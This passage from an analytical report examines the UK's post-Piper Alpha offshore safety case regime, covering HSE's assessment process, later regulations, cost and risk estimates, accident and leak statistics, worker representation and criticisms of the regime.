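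| Frequency of the fire without the valve | Deaths averted in 20 years | Benefit | Cost of valve ÷ benefit | Must the company fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 7.2 | £14.4 million | 0.35 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.72 | £1.44 million | 3.5 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.072 | £144,000 | 35 | No |

No platform operates long enough to show whether its riser will burn once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000, so analysts have to estimate the frequency from other installations and from judgement. A company that does not want to pay for a valve therefore has an incentive to choose a low figure. The example also omits that a valve might save the platform as well as the crew, which strengthens the case for it, but that fitting it could put divers at risk.

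Barrell described quantitative risk assessment (QRA) as a tool for ranking risks and comparing options, to be used with engineering judgement and never mechanically. The regulator also needed specialists who could question an estimated frequency, because a company could appear to meet the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test if that one number was wrong.

### How HSE assessed the cases

A case manager coordinated each assessment. When assessors found a problem, they usually discussed it with the company first. If that did not settle it, they sent an "Issue Note", a formal notice graded at one of four levels. A Level 1 issue had to be resolved before HSE could accept the case, and a Level 2 issue might prevent acceptance. Levels 3 and 4 covered requests for information and confirmations of progress.

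By 31 March 1995 HSE had issued 13 notes at Level 1 and 575 at Level 2, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them. HSE looked more closely at the notes from a limited number of cases and found that about 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15 per cent management systems. The last share is small given how much of Cullen's criticism of Occidental was about management, but a management system is hard to judge from a document, and HSE planned to examine these systems in later inspections.

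In the same sample, about 10 per cent of the notes led to tangible safety improvements. The rest led only to clearer explanations or more information in the documents. HSE argued that the indirect effect of assessment might be at least as great, because companies that expected close scrutiny would make improvements before they submitted their cases. This is plausible, but HSE admitted that it could not easily measure the effect.

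Some of the direct changes were substantial. They cost between about £10,000 and £8 million, and HSE listed examples.

| Installation | Problem HSE raised | What the duty holder did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed platform | Whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable | Brought safety work forward by up to a year, including fire protection for structural steel |
| Fixed platform | Emergency shutdown valve on a riser | Agreed to modify or replace the riser |
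| Fixed platform | Emergency power for the refuge's ventilation | Modified the power supplies |
| Floating production platform | Catastrophic failure of the moorings | Replaced six mooring lines |
| Mobile drilling rig | Access to lifeboats during a fire | Agreed to add heat protection to the routes from the refuge |
| Mobile drilling rig | Basic flaws in the QRA | Redid much of the analysis and resubmitted parts of the case |
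| Mobile drilling rig | Failure to show that the risks were tolerable | Withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain |

HSE's senior managers made the final decision on the case manager's recommendation and told the company and the workforce's representatives in writing. A company could ask HSE's governing Executive to review a refusal, but none had needed to by March 1995.

In the end HSE refused no one. Baily (1996), an HSE inspector, reported in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE had accepted all 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline. This does not show that every case was good when it arrived, because HSE let companies fix problems before it decided, and the rig owner who withdrew never received a decision.

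The pace of acceptance raises a more serious doubt about how rigorous the assessments were. HSE had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by the end of March 1995, but had accepted only 89 by then. It accepted another 136 in the eight months before the deadline, more than in the previous 22 months. HSE must have done much of the assessment earlier, so the late rush does not prove that it lowered its standards. But refusing a case near the deadline would have meant shutting down an installation, which HSE and the operators both had strong reasons to avoid.

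According to Baily, HSE accepted many safety cases on the basis of continuing programmes of work, because there was not enough time to complete all the necessary improvements before November 1995. Some of those programmes covered the risk analysis as well as the equipment. Companies later began to reconsider some of the measures they had promised and to propose alternatives, partly to cut costs.

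Whether a promise improved safety therefore depended on what HSE did afterwards. HSE drew up a rolling three-year inspection plan for each installation, based on the weaknesses its assessors had found. Inspectors checked whether companies had made the promised improvements and whether their audits worked. By August 1996, inspectors had used their legal powers to make a company keep a commitment in its safety case about sharing essential hazard information.

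### The supporting regulations and later versions

A safety case dealt with one installation, and HSE wanted basic goals that applied to all of them. Three further sets of regulations supplied these:

- Regulations of 1995 on management and administration covered the powers of installation managers and, as HSE notes, permits to work.
- Regulations of the same year on fire, explosion and emergency response set goals for preventing these events and protecting people from them.
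- Regulations on design and construction, which covered wells as well as installations, came into force on 30 June 1996 and completed the programme.

The 1995 management regulations and the 1996 design regulations also implemented a European directive on workers in the drilling industries, according to their *Explanatory Notes*.

The 1996 changes replaced the old certificates of fitness with independent verification. The duty holder lists the installation's safety-critical parts and writes a scheme for checking them. Competent people who are independent of the work then examine whether those parts are suitable and in good condition. The duty holder stays legally responsible for the scheme. Verification partly makes up for the limits of acceptance, because someone has to examine the equipment as well as the safety case.

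*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced the 1992 Regulations on 6 April 2006, but kept some of the old rules on combined operations until October 2007. The new regulations replaced the full design safety case with a notification. According to Mondaq, a safety case now lasted for the life of the installation, so companies no longer had to resubmit it every three years. They had to review it thoroughly at least every five years, and HSE gained the power to suspend a case if a revision it had ordered was unacceptable.

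*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* took effect on 19 July 2015 and implemented a European directive on offshore safety. They extended the regime to major environmental incidents and kept the five-year review. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that duty holders must now send the regulator a summary of each review. The 2015 Regulations also made the regulator a "competent authority" consisting of HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, whereas Cullen had wanted a single body within HSE.

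## How was the regime received, and did it make the North Sea safer?

The companies that would have to write the safety cases welcomed Cullen's report, as ministers had. The UK Offshore Operators Association called it a blueprint for the future, and its director general, Harold Hughes, told Oil & Gas Journal that by the end of 1990 operators would have spent £750 million on safety since the disaster. Soon afterwards, his main worry was that HSE might not get enough money or experienced staff, according to the journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990).

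The tax system reduced the cost to the companies of both safety measures and the disaster itself. In the same article Martin Lovegrove, an oil specialist at the bank Kleinwort Benson, estimated that tax relief would shift 64 per cent of the industry's costs after Piper Alpha to the government. He put the loss to Occidental and its partners at about £2 billion before tax but only £210 million after it. On these figures, the owners had much less financial reason to prevent such a disaster than its full cost would suggest.

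Drilling companies were less enthusiastic. Their managers complained that the Regulations responded to a fire on a large production platform and had little to do with drilling. One company had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Some smaller operators had similar complaints.

### What managers and workers said in 1995

These complaints come from HSE's interim evaluation of 1995. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 duty holders (16 operators and five rig owners) and four contractors. HSE did not help choose the companies and did not learn which ones took part, which should have encouraged frank answers. However, managers at three smaller companies were too busy to participate, so the survey may have understated the burden on small firms.

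Most managers supported the regime and said it had focused attention on the biggest risks. Nine of the 21 companies said the Regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Many complained about paperwork and inflexible procedures. Managers found quantitative risk assessment useful for ranking risks, but some doubted the overall figures for potential loss of life, and others struggled to accept results that contradicted their own experience.

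The workforce survey received 1,102 replies to questionnaires handed out at heliports and on flights to Shetland. Of those who replied, 72 per cent said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. Only eight people felt less confident. But almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and more than one in five thought HSE wrote it. Some of the confidence may have come from believing that the regulator had more control than it did. Among safety representatives, 19 per cent did not know that managers had to consult them about the safety case.

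The researchers estimated that the Regulations would cost the industry £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of HSE's forecast. Total spending that followed from Piper Alpha and Cullen's report came to between £2.3 and £2.6 billion.

HSE had predicted that over 15 years the Regulations would cost about £1.6 to £2.4 billion and bring benefits worth £2.6 to £4.6 billion. Only £1.1 billion of those benefits would come from preventing catastrophes like Piper Alpha, and the rest would come from better management reducing ordinary accidents. On these figures, preventing catastrophes would not have covered the cost of the regime, so the economic case also depended on reducing ordinary accidents.

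### The estimated fall in risk

HSE also used its figures for 13 installations to compare risk before and after the planned improvements. The total potential loss of life fell from 4 deaths a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the fall. The installation with the highest individual risk, a small one that was normally unmanned, showed no improvement.

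These figures are weak evidence that the Regulations saved lives. They came from models that the companies and their contractors had built, and the companies wanted HSE to accept the results. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable if the same error affects both figures, but not if a company overestimates how well a new fire wall will work. The "after" figures also assumed that companies would complete all the planned work, some of which they later reconsidered.

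There was no comparison group either, so nobody could tell how much risk would have fallen without the Regulations. The three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons. Companies had also begun improving safety soon after the disaster, and a 1989 law had already required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines.

A rough check against actual deaths raises another doubt. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so 4 deaths a year there would correspond to about 50 across the industry. The Glasgow academic Charles Woolfson, writing in the mid-1990s, counted 400 deaths in 25 years, or 16 a year even with Piper Alpha included. The sample was not representative, and HSE warned against extrapolating from it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models may have overstated the original risk, and perhaps the reduction as well.

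HSE's evaluation described the 70 per cent figure as a potential reduction with several causes. A year later, the HSE inspector Baily cited it as an estimate of what the safety case regime had already achieved.

### Deaths and injuries

Fewer people now die on British offshore installations. Excluding Piper Alpha, Woolfson's total averages about nine deaths a year. Oil and Gas Advancement, a trade publication, reports eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) counts four from 2012 to 2021. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025) reports two in the decade to 2024.

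These numbers are not fully comparable. HSE leaves out deaths on helicopter flights to and from installations, which Woolfson may have included. One helicopter crash in 2009 killed 16 people, twice as many as died on the installations in the decade to 2014/15. But the difference between the numbers is probably too large for definitions alone to explain.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from safety cases. Woolfson wrote that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha, and accused the industry of massaging its injury figures. HSE had expected the benefits of better management to be modest at first, so a delayed improvement could still be partly due to safety cases. But a longer delay also gave other causes, such as automation and smaller crews, more time to contribute. Reported injuries fell from 469 per 100,000 full-time equivalent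 workers in 2012 to 317 in 2021, but *Health & Safety Insight 2025*, from the industry body Offshore Energies UK, reports that injury rates rose again in 2024.

The regime's main purpose was to prevent disasters, and no installation in British waters has had one on the scale of Piper Alpha since. But such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. If they happened once every 25 years on average and the Regulations made no difference, there would still be about a 29 per cent chance of having none in the 31 years since the transition ended in November 1995.

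### Oil and gas leaks

Leaks happen often enough to be tracked statistically, and each could start a major accident. The release data listed on HSE's *Offshore statistics* page begin in 1992, so they can't be used to compare leaks before and after the safety case regime began.

The next table combines HSE's figures up to 2021 with later ones from JPT's *report shines light on offshore oil and gas health and safety*, OEUK (2024) and OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026). The figures for 2024 and 2025 are unvalidated. The third column counts only releases that companies must report under RIDDOR, Britain's general accident-reporting rules. The total also includes releases that European rules made reportable from 2015.

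| Year | All releases | Reportable under RIDDOR | Major releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 105 | 105 | 8 |
| 2016 | 100 | 61 | 2 |
| 2019 | 128 | 61 | 3 |
| 2021 | 91 | 63 | 1 |
| 2022 | 77 | 52 | 2 |
| 2024 | 92 | 62 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 56 | 0 |

HSE also divides releases by oil and gas production. This rate was 67 releases for every million barrels a day in both 2012 and 2021, but the 2021 figure includes 28 releases that only the European rules made reportable. Without them, the 2021 rate would be about 46, roughly 30 per cent lower.

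Most of the fall in RIDDOR releases happened between 2013 and 2016, more than 20 years after Cullen reported, and progress since then has been slight. The total dropped by 25 between 2024 and 2025, but releases reportable only under the European rules accounted for 19 of these. The fall in "significant" releases, the middle category, from 27 to 19 was a more meaningful improvement.

Serious leaks still occur. At least 11 of the releases in 2025 involved 30 kilograms or more of gas or condensate, about the amount that may have started the Piper Alpha disaster. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 releases in the first three months of 2026, compared with 19 a year earlier. One of the 17 was major, a leak of 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

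### Maintenance and official reviews

A safety case can describe a sound system that the company then fails to maintain. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations under Key Programme 3 and found that companies varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment. HSE raised concerns again in 2018, this time about stagnating safety performance, according to its *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025). The industry responded by adopting a set of leadership principles.

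HSE (2025) says that its inspections of 13 operators under those principles led to major safety improvements. But in its general inspections, HSE rated 26 per cent of the topics it examined in 2021 as poor or worse, and Moore gives 30 per cent for 2024. Maintenance was the most common problem in both years. HSE deliberately inspects weaker companies more often, so these percentages probably make the industry look worse than it is. They still show that many installations with accepted safety cases have poor practices.

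In November 2025 HSE told an industry committee that about 60 to 65 per cent of releases were related to equipment integrity, according to the minutes, *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee (OMAHAC)* (Wilson, 2025). HSE had also taken enforcement action over firefighting systems and was planning a webinar on safely isolating equipment and returning it to service. On Piper Alpha, the firefighting systems and the control of isolated equipment had both failed. However, the industry's maintenance backlog was shrinking.

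Official reviews have nevertheless supported the regime. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), written for the first review of the 2015 Regulations, reports the views of duty holders, safety representatives and inspectors, most of whom thought safety cases were the most effective way to control major hazards. In 2020 HSE recommended keeping *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, although it did not think the 2015 changes had made workers safer. This evidence is mostly the opinion of people who work within the system, so it is a better guide to whether they find the regime workable than to how many accidents it prevents.

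Even one part of the regime was hard to evaluate. Researchers tried to compare the costs and benefits of the independent verification introduced in 1996 with those of the old certificates. They had too little cost data and could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes, according to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*.

### Workers' power and pressure to cut costs

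Woolfson mainly criticised the regime for leaving workers too weak to challenge their employers. In a safety case, a company judges its own safety, and workers who know where practice differs from the document may lose their jobs for saying so. Woolfson (1993), in *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*, described how employers marked workers who raised safety concerns as "not required back". Only about 30 per cent of the workforce belonged to a union. Industrial action in 1989 and 1990 had failed to win union recognition, and employers had sacked hundreds of contract workers. The new law against victimisation was of limited help because victimisation is hard to prove.

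Cullen had relied on elected safety representatives, who could also speak for non-union workers. In the 1995 survey, more than 80 per cent of workers said that both managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988. This is evidence against the claim that nothing had changed, but it does not show what happened to the few who complained. At the committee meeting in November 2025, the RMT union said that outspoken safety representatives had been invited to meetings and then disinvited after asking questions. The minutes do not record how often this happened.

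Woolfson also argued that the industry was too close to government and was using goal-setting rules to save money. Almost as soon as Cullen reported, operators had begun to contest the temporary refuges, which might cost £1.5 billion. In the mid-1990s Woolfson and colleagues obtained confidential correspondence about an industry task force, co-chaired by Shell and BP, that had worked with trade department officials to list regulatory procedures to target. When inspectors found serious maintenance failures on Piper B, some nearly a year old, the regulator asked for a written reply within 28 days.

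The correspondence shows that the industry lobbied hard, but it dealt with the trade department and the energy minister, who were no longer responsible for offshore safety. HSE insisted on minimum standards for refuges and obtained costly improvements before accepting some safety cases. Many managers complained instead that HSE's supporting regulations were becoming prescriptive again. Baily defended flexibility by arguing that a company might find a better way to achieve the same reduction in risk. This defence is fair only if inspectors check that the alternative is as good. The Piper B case suggests that they were sometimes too lenient, though one case cannot show how common that was.

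### The growing document

Some specialists who support safety cases think the documents have lost their purpose. An early academic assessment, Smallman (1994), in *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, called the Regulations a major step in the right direction but criticised their technological bias, their difficulties with quantitative risk assessment and their neglect of the environment. The 2015 Regulations added environmental requirements, which made safety cases longer.

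In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), the consultants Thompson and Taylor describe safety cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that most workers never read. Between 1992 and 2015 the number of regulations grew from 17 to 41 and schedules from 8 to 14. HSE expects each document to be self-contained, so companies include enough detail to satisfy specialists in every field. Companies even have to cover windows, rest rooms and lavatories. Thompson and Taylor argue that companies now write safety cases to satisfy an assessor's checklist, although the original purpose was to make them question their own design and operations.

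Some of this length is justified, because an inspector judging whether a company has controlled its hazards needs evidence, and a short summary could hide a weak analysis. Preparing a safety case can also improve an installation even if few people read the result. But the length does not help a night shift that needs to know which valve protects it. Baily reported in 1996 that workers found it hard to relate the documents to their jobs, and Burger heard in 2019 that the documents were still growing and becoming less usable. HSE promised better guidance. Thompson and Taylor want to keep the regime but focus each document on major hazards and the equipment that controls them, with links to the supporting detail.

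### Adoption abroad

Oil companies also used the approach overseas. In the 1995 survey, 15 of the 16 operators said the Regulations had benefited their foreign operations, and three large companies had applied a safety case approach worldwide. Australia adopted a safety case regime for its offshore industry in the 1990s.

The model spread further after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in American waters. A British review under Professor Geoffrey Maitland concluded that the UK regime was broadly robust and had important features that the American one had lacked. The European Union then used the British regime as a template for its 2013 directive on offshore safety.

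In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), the law professor Rena Steinzor argued that the United States should not copy the regime. She doubted that American agencies had the money or expertise to challenge the companies' analysis, and objected that companies and regulators settle safety cases largely out of public view. Supporters can reply that the existing American rules had not prevented Deepwater Horizon, and that any system works badly without skilled inspectors. But a prescriptive rule at least gives an understaffed agency, or an outside critic, a fixed standard to check. American regulators responded to the spill by requiring offshore companies to have safety and environmental management systems, but did not require them to get a safety case accepted.
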